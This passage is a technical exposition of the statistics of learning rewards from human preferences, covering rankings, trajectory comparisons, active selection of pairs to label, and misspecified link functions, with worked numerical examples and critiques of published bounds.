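Splitting rankings into pairs requires keeping all the pairs, or selecting them without regard to the ranking. Suppose an analyst keeps only pairs of responses ranked next to each other. In the example above, A and C are adjacent in about half of the rankings, and A wins 80.6% of those, although it beats C in 88.1% of all rankings. From that pair alone, the analyst would estimate a reward difference of 1.42 instead of 2, and more data would not correct the error.

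### How much information a ranking contains

The Fisher information in a ranking is the sum of the information in its successive choices. For each choice, it is the covariance matrix of the remaining responses' feature vectors, weighted by their probabilities of being chosen. The inverse of the expected total, divided by n, is the large-sample covariance of the full-likelihood estimate from n rankings. (The formula that Zhu and colleagues print counts each pair twice. At K = 2 it gives twice the information in a Bradley-Terry label.)

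When each ranking is split into pairs, let S be the expected Hessian of one ranking's loss and g the gradient of that loss, both at the true parameters. The estimator's large-sample covariance is S⁻¹E[ggᵀ]S⁻¹/n. This is never smaller than the covariance of the full-likelihood estimator, because maximum likelihood is asymptotically the most efficient estimator in this class.

The difference is easy to calculate when annotators repeatedly rank the same K equally good responses. The table shows how many independent pairwise labels, spread evenly over the same responses, would give the same variance as one ranking. This number is 2(K − 1 − 1/2 − … − 1/K) for the full likelihood and 3K(K − 1)/(2(K + 1)) for split pairs. The last column shows how often a nominal 95% Wald interval contains the truth if the analyst treats the split pairs as independent.

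| Responses ranked | Pairs in the ranking | Value, full likelihood | Value, split pairs | Intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 3 | 2.33 | 2.25 | 91% |
| 4 | 6 | 3.83 | 3.60 | 87% |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 | 72% |

Splitting rankings into pairs loses little accuracy here. It needs 6% more rankings than the full likelihood to reach the same accuracy for K = 4, and 14% more for K = 9. Overconfidence is a larger danger, because the 36 dependent pairs from a ranking of nine responses contain far less information than 36 independent labels. The covariance formula for split pairs corrects this. When K responses are equally good, asking only for the best one provides as much information as 2(K − 1)/K pairwise labels, which is less than two for any K.

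Zhu and colleagues simulated both estimators with K = 4 and K = 9, using up to 500 rankings. They drew three-dimensional features and weights from a Gaussian distribution. Both estimators converged, but the full-likelihood estimator had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger for K = 9, as the theory predicts.

### Finite-sample bounds for rankings

The printed finite-sample bounds favour the split estimator instead. With Σ now averaging x xᵀ over all pairs in all n rankings, Zhu and colleagues bound the full-likelihood error ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_A by

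C · √( K⁴(d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB² ), with γ = e^(−4LB).

The bound for split pairs has no K⁴, and its γ is the same as for ordinary pairwise labels. For K = 4 and LB = 1, the full likelihood would need about 8,400 times as many rankings as splitting to make the first term under the root the same size. But in large samples the full likelihood needs slightly fewer rankings than splitting, so its bound is a poor guide to its actual accuracy. Zhu and colleagues say that the dependence on K is probably loose.

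The previous section's likelihood-ratio confidence set for N candidate reward functions also works for rankings, with the same threshold of log(N/δ) for any K. This is because Plackett-Luce probabilities add up to 1 over all rankings, so the expected likelihood ratio between a wrong reward function and the true one is still 1.

The same threshold fails for the split likelihood, which gives some probability to impossible cycles. Suppose three responses are equally good and a candidate gives them rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The expected split-likelihood ratio is 1.16 for one ranking and exceeds 20 after 20 rankings. When K is even, dividing the split log-likelihood by K − 1 fixes this. The pairs can be arranged into K − 1 rounds, as in a round-robin tournament, so that no response appears twice in a round and the labels within each round are independent. Because the exponential function is convex,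 the expected ratio after the division is at most 1. However, a ranking of four responses then counts as only two independent pairs.

### Do longer rankings reduce the number needed?

Neither of the bounds above improves as K grows, even though a longer ranking contains more information. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, prove an improvement for an algorithm that chooses which responses the annotator ranks. If it asks for K responses in each of T rounds, its suboptimality is at most of order

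d/√(KT) + d²e^(6B)/T

when it splits the rankings, up to logarithms. This result requires K² to be at most a multiple of d that depends on B. With the full likelihood, the second term has an extra factor of K⁴. For large T the first term dominates, and the number of rankings needed for a given accuracy falls in proportion to 1/K.

T may have to be very large before the second term falls below the first. With five features, rankings of five responses and B = 1, this takes about 20 million rounds with splitting and 8 trillion with the full likelihood, ignoring constants and logarithms.

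Lee and colleagues also prove that no method can achieve suboptimality below order d/(K√T). The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of √K, although the paper describes the gap as a factor of K in one place and the bounds as matching in another. The bounds leave open whether the number of rankings needed falls like 1/K or 1/K². The amount of information in a ranking suggests 1/K. Each ranking consists of K − 1 choices, and with feature vectors of length at most 1, the Fisher information from each choice has trace at most 1, so the total information per ranking grows at most linearly with K.

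In their synthetic experiment, with five features and 100 possible responses to each prompt, performance improved as K rose from 2 to 10. After 200 rounds with K = 5, the suboptimality was 0.02 with splitting and 0.04 with the full likelihood. Splitting did better here because the full-likelihood version has to approximate an expectation over rankings when it chooses responses. Zhu and colleagues' simulations did not have this problem. Longer rankings also helped on two real datasets of prompts and answers. But a reward model generated those rankings, so the experiments do not test whether people rank long lists as the Plackett-Luce model assumes. Zhu and colleagues keep K small because people struggle to compare many items, and they cite advice to show people no more than seven.

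Ranking several responses makes better use of annotators' time than labeling separate pairs if they spend most of it reading, but not if they spend most of it deciding. Sorting four equally good responses by comparing two at a time takes at least 4.6 comparisons on average, and the resulting ranking is only as informative as 3.8 independent labels. For nine responses, the figures are 18.5 comparisons and 12.3 labels. Ranking requires less reading, however, because an annotator reads four responses to rank them but would read almost eight to produce 3.8 separate labels.

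### Comparing trajectories

A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions τ = (s₁, a₁, …, s_H, a_H), and the number of steps H is called the horizon. It might record a robot's movements or an assistant's side of a long conversation. The usual model adds up the rewards of the steps and applies the logistic link to the difference in totals:

P(τ preferred to τ') = σ( Σ_h r(s_h, a_h) − Σ_h r(s'_h, a'_h) ).

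For a linear reward, the feature difference becomes

x = Σ_h φ(s_h, a_h) − Σ_h φ(s'_h, a'_h).

Once x has this new meaning, the log-likelihood, its gradient and the confidence ellipsoid keep the same form.

What changes is the possible size of x. If no step's feature vector is longer than L, the summed vectors can differ by 2HL, so the reward range can reach 2HLB and the slope floor becomes

γ = 1/(2 + e^(2HLB) + e^(−2HLB)).

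Zhu and colleagues print this without e^(2HLB), presumably by mistake, since the printed value exceeds 1/4, the logistic function's maximum slope. If the rewards of two steps can differ by up to 0.5, 1/γ is 4.3 for a single step, 150 for ten steps and 22,000 for twenty. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021) also note in *Dueling RL* that their bound on a trajectory's features can depend on H. They allow features that are not sums over steps, so a trajectory's score can depend on the order of events.

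The exponential growth is a worst case. If the differences at twenty steps are independent with a standard deviation of 0.25, their sum has a standard deviation of only 1.1, and labels are still informative for differences of that size. A confidence set that uses each pair's own slope benefits from these smaller differences, but one based on γ does not. Developers can also limit the range of differences by showing annotators short segments or pairs of trajectories of similar quality.

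Annotators might instead judge the average reward per step. The reward range then stays fixed as H grows, but each step has less influence. Suppose two twenty-step trajectories differ only at one step, by a reward of 1. An annotator prefers the better trajectory 73% of the time when judging totals, but 51% of the time when judging averages. The number of labels needed to estimate the reward difference at that step with a standard error of 0.1 rises from about 510 to about 160,000.

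### What a trajectory label says about single steps

A label comparing two trajectories gives information only about the difference in their total reward. If a robot starts well and then drops a cup, a label against that trajectory does not show which step was at fault. Information about single steps comes from combining labels. Comparing trajectories that differ at only one step isolates that step, and when an action appears in many different trajectories, their labels gradually separate its effect from the effects of other actions.

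No number of labels can fully determine the rewards at individual steps. For example, adding 0.1 to every reward at the first step and subtracting 0.1 from every reward at the second leaves all totals unchanged. This ambiguity does not affect the best policy, which depends only on expected totals.

Annotators compare what happened in two trajectories, not the policies behind them, so chance affects which policy wins. Suppose one policy earns a total of 10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0, while another always earns 1. The first has the higher average, 3 against 1, but its trajectories win only 49% of comparisons. Counting wins would therefore favour the worse policy, so an analyst has to estimate the rewards first and then average them. Pacchiano and colleagues define the probability that one policy is preferred to another by applying the link to the difference between their average scores,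 which gives 88% here rather than the 49% that annotators would produce.

Annotators could also compare two actions in the same state, judging each by the total reward that would follow if all later actions were optimal. Zhu and colleagues show that the usual confidence bound then applies to this optimal future value. Acting greedily on the estimate works if the comparisons cover every direction well. Otherwise, pessimism is difficult, because it requires a lower bound on the value of every candidate policy, but these labels only provide bounds for optimal behaviour.

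### When trajectory labels suffice for offline learning

Learning a good policy may not require knowing the reward of every step. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, study a fixed dataset of n trajectories from some existing policy. Each step has a hidden reward between 0 and 1, and each trajectory has one numerical label whose mean is the total. Their guarantee requires four conditions:

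- The class of reward functions contains the true one.
- The class of value functions can represent the expected future rewards of the policies under consideration.
- The value class is complete. Take any value function in it and any candidate reward, and add the reward for the current step to the expected value of the next. The result must again belong to the class.
- The data cover the best policy step by step. At every step, the best policy reaches each combination of state and action at most C times as often as the existing policy does.

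The last condition is much weaker than covering whole trajectories. If the existing policy chooses between two actions at random, C can be 2, but a policy that always follows a particular sequence of twenty actions is about a million times as likely to produce that sequence as the existing policy is.

The algorithm alternates between two steps. It first looks for a reward function and a value function that fit the data but make the current policy look poor compared with the existing one. It then shifts the policy towards actions with a high value. If the conditions hold exactly and the algorithm runs long enough, its suboptimality is of order H²√(C/n), up to logarithms, so of order H⁴C/ε² trajectories are enough for a suboptimality of ε.

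Ren and Xie prove that order H⁴/ε² trajectories are necessary even with two actions, deterministic transitions and C at most 2. Because C is bounded here, the result confirms the dependence on H and n but not the dependence on C, which they claim it also confirms. They compare it with a known lower bound of order H³/ε² trajectories for data that include a reward at every step. Labelling that many trajectories at all H steps also takes order H⁴/ε² labels, so if learning from step rewards attains that bound, using one label per trajectory instead increases the order of the number of trajectories but not of labels.

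For pairwise preferences, the algorithm uses the logistic loss instead of squared error. The guarantee keeps the factor H²√(C/n) but multiplies it by factors that depend on the link function over total rewards from 0 to H. These additional factors can grow exponentially with H, which is easy to miss if they are treated as constants. If total rewards enter the logistic link unscaled and H = 20, the link's slope at the largest possible difference between two totals is about 2 × 10⁻⁹.

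These results depend on the outcome being a sum over steps. Suppose instead that the outcome is 1 only if all H steps succeed, as with a proof that is valid only if every line is. Ren and Xie construct problems of this kind where C is still at most 2, but any method needs at least 2^(H−2) trajectories to bring its expected suboptimality below 1/8 on all of them. With twenty steps, that is about 262,000 trajectories. So many are needed because nearly every trajectory in the data fails, and a failure gives little information about which steps were wrong.

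For some other rules that combine step rewards, Ren and Xie obtain polynomial bounds with two additional coefficients. One measures how well outcomes distinguish different step rewards, and the other measures how well the recursion for future value preserves those differences. The first can be infinite even for an ordinary sum, since moving 0.1 of reward from one step to another leaves every total unchanged. Their guarantee for sums does not depend on this coefficient, so an algorithm can learn a policy efficiently even when the individual step rewards are not identifiable.

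### The cost of unknown transitions

Calculating a policy's value from an estimated reward requires knowing which states its actions lead to. Zhu and colleagues assume that the transition probabilities are known, so they can compute the average features of each policy's trajectories exactly. The pessimistic guarantee also holds with these averages in place of the features of single responses.

Estimating the transitions adds a second source of error. Suppose that for every state and action, the estimated probability of any set of next states is wrong by at most η. With rewards between 0 and 1, the estimated value of a policy over H steps is then wrong by at most ηH(H − 1)/2. For η = 0.01 and H = 20, this is 1.9 on a scale from 0 to 20. Additional trajectories reduce this error, even without preference labels, but more labels on the same trajectories do not. Ren and Xie's algorithm uses the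 completeness condition to learn about transitions from the trajectories in its dataset.

Published bounds do not isolate this cost well. For an online algorithm that compares trajectories over T rounds, Pacchiano and colleagues bound the regret by order SHd√T with known transitions, where S is the number of states. With unknown transitions and A actions, their bound is of order

(√d + H² + S)√(dT) + √(SATH).

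With S = 100, H = 20, d = 50 and A = 10, the first bound is about 100,000√T and the second about 3,700√T, ignoring logarithmic factors. An algorithm can ignore the transitions, so knowing them cannot make the problem harder. The larger first bound must therefore come from a looser analysis or a less efficient algorithm.

For a language model that writes a single response, the transitions are known exactly, because each new token is added to the text. They become uncertain when the next state depends on something outside the model, such as a user's reply or the output of a tool.

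## What is gained when the algorithm chooses which pairs to label?

Most of the guarantees so far take the labelled pairs as given and assume that they cover the right responses. An algorithm that chooses the pairs can ensure this coverage itself. Which pairs it should choose depends on whether showing a bad response does harm. It does none when the readers are paid annotators, so the aim is to learn the reward from as few labels as possible. When users read the responses, the aim is low regret, which is suboptimality summed over the rounds. Each round's suboptimality is the average for the two policies that produced the responses.

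### The most uncertain pair

Take a linear reward, and let V be λI plus the sum of x xᵀ over the pairs labelled so far. The confidence interval for a pair with feature difference x has a half-width proportional to √q, where

q = xᵀV⁻¹x.

Labelling the pair once more adds x xᵀ to V, so q becomes q/(1 + q) by the Sherman–Morrison formula. A label therefore halves q if q was 1 but hardly changes it if q was 0.01, which suggests labelling the pair with the largest q.

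Minimizing the volume of the whole confidence set leads to the same rule. Adding x xᵀ to V multiplies its determinant by 1 + q, and for a given radius the volume of the ellipsoid is proportional to 1/√det V, so the pair with the largest q shrinks the volume most. Statisticians call a set of pairs D-optimal if no other way of allocating the same number of labels gives a larger determinant.

The determinant also limits how long large uncertainties can last. Let λ be at least the squared length of the longest feature difference, so that q never exceeds 1. After T labels the determinant has grown by a factor of at most (1 + T/d)^d, and q ≤ 2 log(1 + q) for q between 0 and 1. The values of q at the moments of labelling therefore satisfy

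Σ q_t ≤ 2d log(1 + T/d).

A pair's q never rises as labels accumulate, and the algorithm always labels the pair with the largest q. After T labels, every pair it could have chosen therefore has a q of at most (2d/T) log(1 + T/d), with no assumption about coverage.

A D-optimal design removes the logarithm. For any design, the average of xᵀΣ⁻¹x over the labelled pairs is d, so its value for the worst pair is at least d. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that a D-optimal design lowers that value to exactly d. In the earlier example, comparing all pairs of ten items gave every pair a variance of 9, whereas the chain's worst pair had 81.

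With nine unknown weights, the earlier formula gave 14,400 labels for an error of 0.2 over the labelled pairs. Under a D-optimal design, nine times as many labels, about 130,000, keep the error on every pair below 0.2. The feature difference between two policies is an average of the feature differences of individual pairs, so the greedy policy is then at most 0.2 below the best one, and pessimism is no longer necessary.

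Since q doesn't depend on the labels, the analyst can list all the pairs in advance, and the fixed-design confidence set remains valid. But the rule therefore ignores the slope of the link. It favours long feature differences, which often have large reward gaps and nearly certain labels. For a single feature with weight w, a label on a pair with reward difference z carries information z²σ'(z)/w² about w. The information is largest at z ≈ 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time.

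Intermediate responses help for the same reason. Estimating a reward difference of 10 with a standard error of 0.1 takes 2.2 million labels if annotators compare the two responses directly. If three responses lie between them, spaced 2.5 apart, comparing neighbours takes about 23,000 labels in total. The algorithm needs reward estimates to find such responses, so its choices depend on earlier labels, and the analyst needs a confidence sequence.

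### Optimism and low regret

In the four-response problem where the greedy policy failed, the D-optimal plan uses half of the labels to compare a₁ with a₃ and half to compare a₂ with a₄. After 100 labels, the estimate of the first weight, whose true value is −1, has a standard error of about 0.23. The greedy policy then almost never picks a₁ or a₂. With the original dataset, it made that mistake 27% of the time, however large the dataset was. But the plan never stops showing a₁ and a₂. The responses it shows are on average 0.55 worse than a₄, so the regret over 10,000 rounds is 5,500. If the algorithm dropped a₁ and a₂ once the labels had ruled them out and compared only a₃ with a₄, its regret would fall to 0.05 per round.

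An optimistic algorithm chooses the policy with the highest value that the confidence set allows. Suppose the set contains the true reward function, and the values it allows for the chosen policy form an interval of half-width w. The upper end of that interval is at least the best policy's value, and the chosen policy's true value is at most 2w below the upper end, so the chosen policy is at most 2w worse than the best one. The pessimistic bound depends instead on the interval for the best policy. Optimism is dangerous with a fixed dataset because no new labels arrive to narrow a wide interval. Online, a policy with a wide interval either turns out to be good or leads to labels that narrow the interval.

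Pacchiano and colleagues adapt this idea to comparisons of trajectories. With known transitions, each round of their algorithm has five steps, where φ(π) is the average feature vector of policy π's trajectories:

1. Estimate the weights by regularised maximum likelihood, and project the estimate onto the allowed set of weights.
2. Compute a confidence radius β that is valid in all rounds at once.
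3. Keep every policy that might still be the best. A policy π stays if, for every other policy π', the estimated value of π minus that of π' is at least −β‖φ(π) − φ(π')‖, with the norm taken in V⁻¹.
4. Among the policies kept, choose the two with the largest ‖φ(π) − φ(π')‖.
5. Run both policies, obtain a label for the two trajectories, and update V.

Here V is computed from the policies' average features, but annotators see only sampled trajectories. Accounting for this difference with a matrix concentration inequality requires a larger β.

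The regret bound combines steps 3 and 4. If the confidence set contains the true weights, the best policy π* survives step 3. Take either of the two chosen policies, π. Because π also survived, its estimated value is at most β‖φ(π*) − φ(π)‖ below that of π*, and the estimation error adds at most the same amount again. Step 4 could have chosen the pair (π*, π), so the pair it did choose is at least as uncertain. If q_t is the squared uncertainty of the chosen pair, the suboptimality in round t is at most 2β√q_t. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality and the determinant bound,

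regret ≤ 2β · √(T Σ q_t) ≤ 2β · √(2dT log(1 + T/d)).

Since β is of order √d/γ, the regret is of order d√T/γ up to logarithmic factors, and the average regret per round falls as 1/√T. The constants are large. With five features, δ = 0.05, and feature vectors and weights of length at most 1, no policy can lose more than 2 per round, but the theorem's bound, as printed, falls below 2 per round only after about 40 million rounds.

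In the version of the bound given in the paper's abstract, SHd√T, S is the limit on the length of the weights. The previous section wrongly describes S as the number of states, which does not appear in the bound. When this limit is 1, the example in that section gives 1,000√T for known transitions and 3,700√T for unknown ones, so knowing the transitions does lower the bound.

### Eluder dimension

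The determinant argument needs a fixed feature map. For general reward functions, the usual substitute is the eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013. It measures how many times in a row a new pair can be surprising given all the earlier ones. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop*, define it for a class of preference functions as follows. A pair x is α-independent of pairs x₁, …, x_n if the class contains two functions f₁ and f₂ with

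√( Σ_i (f₁(x_i) − f₂(x_i))² ) ≤ α but f₁(x) − f₂(x) ≥ α.

A pair is α-independent of earlier pairs if two candidate functions can nearly agree on the earlier pairs and still differ by more than α on the new one. The α-eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some α' ≥ α, each pair is α'-independent of those before it.

For preference probabilities that are linear in d features, the eluder dimension is of order d, up to a logarithm. For other classes it can be very large even when the logarithm of the number of functions is small. Suppose one of a million responses beats every other 90% of the time, and all other comparisons are even. There are a million candidate functions, one for each possible winner, so the threshold for the likelihood-based confidence set is only 16.8 at the 95% level. But comparing two ordinary responses gives almost no information about the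 rest, so the eluder dimension is at least about half a million. The eluder dimension determines how many different pairs the algorithm may have to try, while the logarithm of the number of functions determines how accurately labels fix the reward on the labelled pairs.

The algorithm in *Human-in-the-loop* has the same structure as the one above. It fits the preference function by least squares, keeps the policies that no other policy clearly beats, and runs the most uncertain pair. The paper measures regret in preference probability, adding up the probability that the best policy beats each chosen policy, minus 1/2. If the class has N functions and eluder dimension d_E, the part of the regret that comes from learning preferences is at most of order

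√( d_E · T · log(N/δ) )

over T episodes, up to logarithms, and learning the transitions adds a similar term. With linear preference probabilities and linear transition models, this matches a lower bound in the numbers of features and episodes, and a gap of √H remains in the horizon.

With a logistic link, the exponential dependence on the reward range returns. The paper's bound on the eluder dimension is then of order dr², where r is the ratio of the link's largest slope to its smallest. For reward differences of up to 2, r² is 5.7, and for differences of up to 10 it is 30 million. Measuring regret in probability also makes very poor responses look little worse than moderately poor ones. A response whose reward is lower by 10 adds 0.5 to the regret, and one whose reward is lower by 2 adds 0.38.

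### Asking for fewer labels

These algorithms have to search over pairs of policies, which nobody knows how to do efficiently even in small problems. *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) replaces the search with random noise. Its polynomial-time algorithm for linear problems adds Gaussian noise to the estimated reward and the estimated future values, then acts greedily on the result. The noise is largest in the directions where the data are least informative, so uncertain policies sometimes look best and the algorithm tries them.

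The algorithm compares a trajectory from the current greedy policy with one from the previous round's policy. Wu and Sun warn against the common practice of drawing both trajectories from the same policy. As that policy becomes more deterministic, the two trajectories become nearly identical, so labeling them provides almost no information.

The algorithm also skips labels that it doesn't need. It draws two reward functions from a Gaussian distribution around the estimate, with covariance s²V⁻¹, and requests a label only if their expected disagreement about the pair exceeds a threshold ε. This disagreement is 2s√(q/π), or about 1.13s√q, so the test is a threshold on the same uncertainty as before. The determinant bound then limits the number of labels to

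(8s²d/(πε²)) · log(1 + T/d).

With d = 5, s = 1 and ε = 0.2, the limit is about 3,900 labels in a million rounds. Halving the threshold quadruples the limit and leaves less error in the rounds without a label. Wu and Sun show that their trade-off between regret and the number of labels is close to the best possible. However, their bounds grow polynomially with 1/γ, which is about 22,000 for ten steps with rewards between 0 and 1.

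### Raising the comparison policy in stages

Part of this exponential number of labels comes from comparing responses with a much weaker opponent. Many online methods draw one response from the current policy and the other from the reference policy. Suppose the reference response has reward 0 and the current policy is choosing between responses with rewards 8 and 10. These beat the reference 99.97% and 99.995% of the time, and separating the two frequencies by two standard errors takes about 18,000 labels for each response. Against an opponent with reward 8, they win 50% and 88% of the time, so ten labels for each are enough.

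*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm based on this observation, called SE-POPO. It runs in about R_max stages, where R_max is the reward range. Within a stage, the second response in each pair always comes from a fixed policy, called the sampler. In the first stage, the sampler is the reference policy. The algorithm improves its own policy against the sampler for T rounds, and the resulting policy becomes the sampler for the next stage.

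In each round, the algorithm maximises the DPO likelihood plus a bonus, which is a constant times the predicted probability that the policy's response is preferred to the sampler's. This makes it optimistic about preference probabilities, whereas earlier methods add a bonus for high reward.

A stage makes progress even when the sampler is poor. If the best response has a reward 10 higher than the sampler's, it wins almost every comparison. Each stage is guaranteed to produce a policy that beats the sampler nearly as often as the best response would. A policy that wins 95% of comparisons has a reward about 2.9 higher than the sampler's, and verifying a 95% win rate doesn't take exponentially many labels. Successive stages thus produce increasingly good responses between the first sampler's and the best.

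When the sampler is good enough, winning more often against it also means having a higher reward. Let y* be the best response, y the policy's response and y' the sampler's. The preference-to-reward lemma says that if r(y) − r(y') ≤ 1, then

r(y*) − r(y) ≤ 20 R_max · [ P(y* preferred to y') − P(y preferred to y') ].

The proof, for R_max ≥ 1, has three cases:

- y beats y' at most 73% of the time, because its reward is at most 1 higher. If y* beats y' more than 80% of the time, the bracket is at least 0.05, and 20 R_max times 0.05 is R_max, the largest possible shortfall.
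- y* beats y' at least half the time, because no response is better than y*. If y beats y' less than 45% of the time, the bracket is again at least 0.05.
- Otherwise both reward differences from y' lie between −0.5 and 1.5, where the logistic slope is at least 0.149, so the shortfall is less than seven times the bracket.

For R_max = 10 the factor is 200. Without the condition on the sampler it could be as large as 1/γ, about 22,000.

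The final theorem says that SE-POPO finds a policy with suboptimality at most ε from a number of labels of order

d · R_max⁷ · log(N/δ)/ε²,

up to logarithms, where N is the number of candidate reward functions. With T labels per stage, the suboptimality is of order R_max³√(d log(N/δ)/T). One power of R_max comes from the lemma and another from errors that accumulate over the stages. The third is there because a prompt on which the sampler is still poor can cost up to R_max. Solving for T gives R_max⁶, and the number of stages supplies the seventh power.

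Chen and colleagues describe this as the first polynomial bound of its kind, answering an open question from 2024. It is consistent with the exponential number of comparisons needed to measure a large reward difference directly, because the algorithm does not need to estimate how much worse the worst responses are. Ignoring constants, however, R_max⁷ is smaller than e^(R_max) only once the range exceeds about 21.

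The theorem also assumes that preference probabilities are linear in d known features, which is not true of a logistic link applied to a linear reward. An extension replaces d with a quantity related to the eluder dimension. Known bounds on the eluder dimension for logistic models grow with the squared slope ratio, so this quantity could reintroduce an exponential factor. It is not clear from the theorem whether this happens for linear rewards.

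The experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in three iterations, using preferences from another model. The first two columns give win rates judged by that preference model. The last two give results on public benchmarks that use a different judge.

| Method, after three iterations | Win rate, held-out prompts | Win rate, AlpacaEval prompts | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | MT-Bench |
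|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 72.4% | 91.3% | 36.1% | 8.28 |
| XPO (bonus for high reward) | 73.0% | 91.8% | 38.2% | 8.21 |
| SE-POPO | 73.3% | 92.4% | 40.1% | 8.39 |

SE-POPO came first in every column of the table, but the margins were small and the table has no error bars. Chen and colleagues chose the size of the bonus by performance on AlpacaEval, so the gain there may be partly due to tuning. More importantly, the version they tested has no stages. It draws both responses from the current policy, as the two baselines do, and differs from them only in the bonus. The table is therefore evidence about the bonus but doesn't test the use of stages, which is what removes the exponential factor.

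A separate comparison using iterative DPO comes closer to testing that idea. One run drew both responses from the latest policy, and the other drew one from the latest policy and one from the initial policy. After three iterations, the win rates were 91.2% and 89.4%, respectively. The average rewards were −0.02 and −2.63 if the paper's table has these two numbers swapped, as its main results suggest. Using the initial policy thus had little effect on the win rate but clearly lowered the average reward, as the theory predicts.

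### Greedy sampling and logarithmic regret

With a Kullback-Leibler penalty, an online algorithm can do without deliberate exploration. Wu and colleagues analyse a method that draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, refits the reward by maximum likelihood, and switches to the exact solution of the penalised objective for the fitted reward. It has no bonus and no confidence set. For rewards between 0 and 1, its regret on the penalised objective over T rounds is at most of order

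e^(1/τ) · d_E · log(NT/δ),

where d_E is again an eluder dimension, here for reward differences. For fixed τ, this grows only logarithmically with T if d_E does too.

The objective itself produces exploration. The exact solution multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/τ), which lies between 1 and e^(1/τ), and divides by an average of such factors. Every response therefore keeps at least e^(−1/τ) of its reference probability, which is 13.5% for τ = 0.5. A response whose fitted reward is too low keeps appearing, and its labels eventually correct the error.

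The logarithm arises because the penalised objective is flat around its maximum. An earlier section showed that a reward error of D lowers that objective by at most D²/(8τ). A policy that picks the highest fitted reward can instead lose D. Suppose the error after t rounds is 1/√t. Over a million rounds, losses of 1/√t add up to about 2,000, while the penalised losses of 1/(4t), with τ = 0.5, add up to 3.6.

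This doesn't contradict the lower bounds of order √T for unpenalised reward, because those bounds are for a different loss. Their proofs use problems in which two responses differ in reward by about 1/√T, too little to tell from T labels which is better. Picking the worse one every time loses √T reward in total. Under the penalised objective, if the reference policy chooses the two responses with equal probability, the best policy chooses them with nearly equal probability. Choosing uniformly at random therefore falls short of the best policy by only 1/(8τT) per round, or 1/(8τ) in total.

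The policy that maximises the penalised objective still loses true reward on average in every round. Suppose two responses have rewards 1 and 0, the reference policy picks each half the time, and τ = 0.5. The optimal policy then picks the better response 88% of the time, so it loses an average of 0.12 reward per round, or about 119,000 over a million rounds. None of this loss counts as regret on the penalised objective.

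Reducing τ lowers that loss but raises the bound. With two responses and an even reference policy, guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.01 per round requires a τ of about 0.036, which makes e^(1/τ) about 10¹². Wu and colleagues note that optimistic algorithms avoid this exponential factor but need more computation. If their regret grows like log(T)/τ, the best τ is of order 1/√T, and the total loss in true reward is again of order √T, up to logarithms.

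Even at τ = 0.1, a common setting used in the SE-POPO experiments, the factor is 22,000. Ignoring constants, with d_E = 5, a million candidate functions and δ = 0.05, the bound exceeds the number of rounds for about the first 3.5 million rounds. A wider reward range makes the bound worse, because the exponent becomes R_max/τ and the lower bound on the slope falls. The method also keeps comparing against the reference policy, the weak opponent that SE-POPO is designed to replace.

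In simulations with six possible responses and τ = 1, greedy sampling had slightly higher regret than optimistic algorithms, and its regret grew at a similar rate. The exponential factor is only 2.7 at that setting, so the simulations don't show how greedy sampling performs when τ is small.

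## What if the link function is wrong or unknown?

The guarantees so far assume that annotators follow a known link function, usually the logistic one. If they don't, maximum likelihood still converges to a particular reward as labels accumulate, but that reward may differ from the true one and can depend on which pairs the annotators compared.

### What maximum likelihood converges to

Let p_i be the true probability that the first response wins pair i, however it arises. The expected log-likelihood of one label under weights θ is

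p_i log σ(θᵀx_i) + (1 − p_i) log σ(−θᵀx_i).

This is a constant minus the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true label distribution and the model's. With many labels, the estimate therefore approaches the weights θ° that minimise the average divergence over the labelled pairs. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) uses the same divergence and shows that, when the model is correct, its average over all pairs is zero only if every fitted reward difference is right. When the model is wrong, there may be no θ that brings the average to zero, and θ° then depends on how often each pair appears.

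Consider again the annotator who follows the Bradley-Terry model but presses the wrong button 5% of the time. When the true reward difference is 1, the annotator picks the better response 70.8% of the time, so the fitted difference is 0.89. When the true difference is 5, the annotator picks the better response 94.4% of the time, and the fitted difference is only 2.82.

Suppose response A is better than a baseline by 4 and response B by 5. Annotators compare B with the baseline directly, but A only through a chain of three intermediate responses, in steps of 1. With unlimited labels, A's fitted reward is 3.54 above the baseline and B's is 2.82, so the model ranks them in the wrong order. The model still fits every labelled pair perfectly, so new labels on the same pairs would not reveal the error. If annotators compared A with the baseline directly, its fitted reward would be 2.65 and the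 order would be right. The labels saved by using intermediate responses in the previous section therefore depend on the link being correct.

*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* avoids this dependence by fixing the target in advance. It converts each pair's preference probability to log-odds, then finds the scores whose differences best fit those log-odds by least squares, weighting all pairs equally. These scores exist whether or not the Bradley-Terry model holds. But computing them requires an estimate of the preference probability for every pair, which is easier to get for a short list of language models than for all the responses one model can write.

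### Confidence sets around the wrong value

The earlier confidence sets shrink around θ° as labels accumulate, so they eventually exclude the true weights θ* if θ* differs from θ°. With the annotator above and a single pair whose true reward difference is 1, the estimated difference approaches 0.89. The 95% Wald interval misses the true difference about half the time at 1,400 labels and almost always at 10,000. The interval from Zhu and colleagues' lemma, in its version for an exact minimiser and a reward range of 2, is wider and misses about half the time at about 18,000 labels.

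Confidence sequences also fail. Their proof requires each label to multiply the likelihood ratio between a wrong θ and θ* by a factor whose expected value is exactly 1. For this annotator, the factor's expected value is 1.0027 at the fitted value of 0.89. The log-likelihood advantage of θ° over θ* grows in proportion to n, while the threshold of the confidence set grows only with log n, so the set eventually excludes θ*.

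Statisticians often respond to a doubtful model with a sandwich variance, the kind of formula that corrected the overconfident intervals for split rankings. With H as in the Wald interval and G the average of (y_i − σ(θ̂ᵀx_i))² x_i x_iᵀ, it is

H⁻¹ G H⁻¹ / n.

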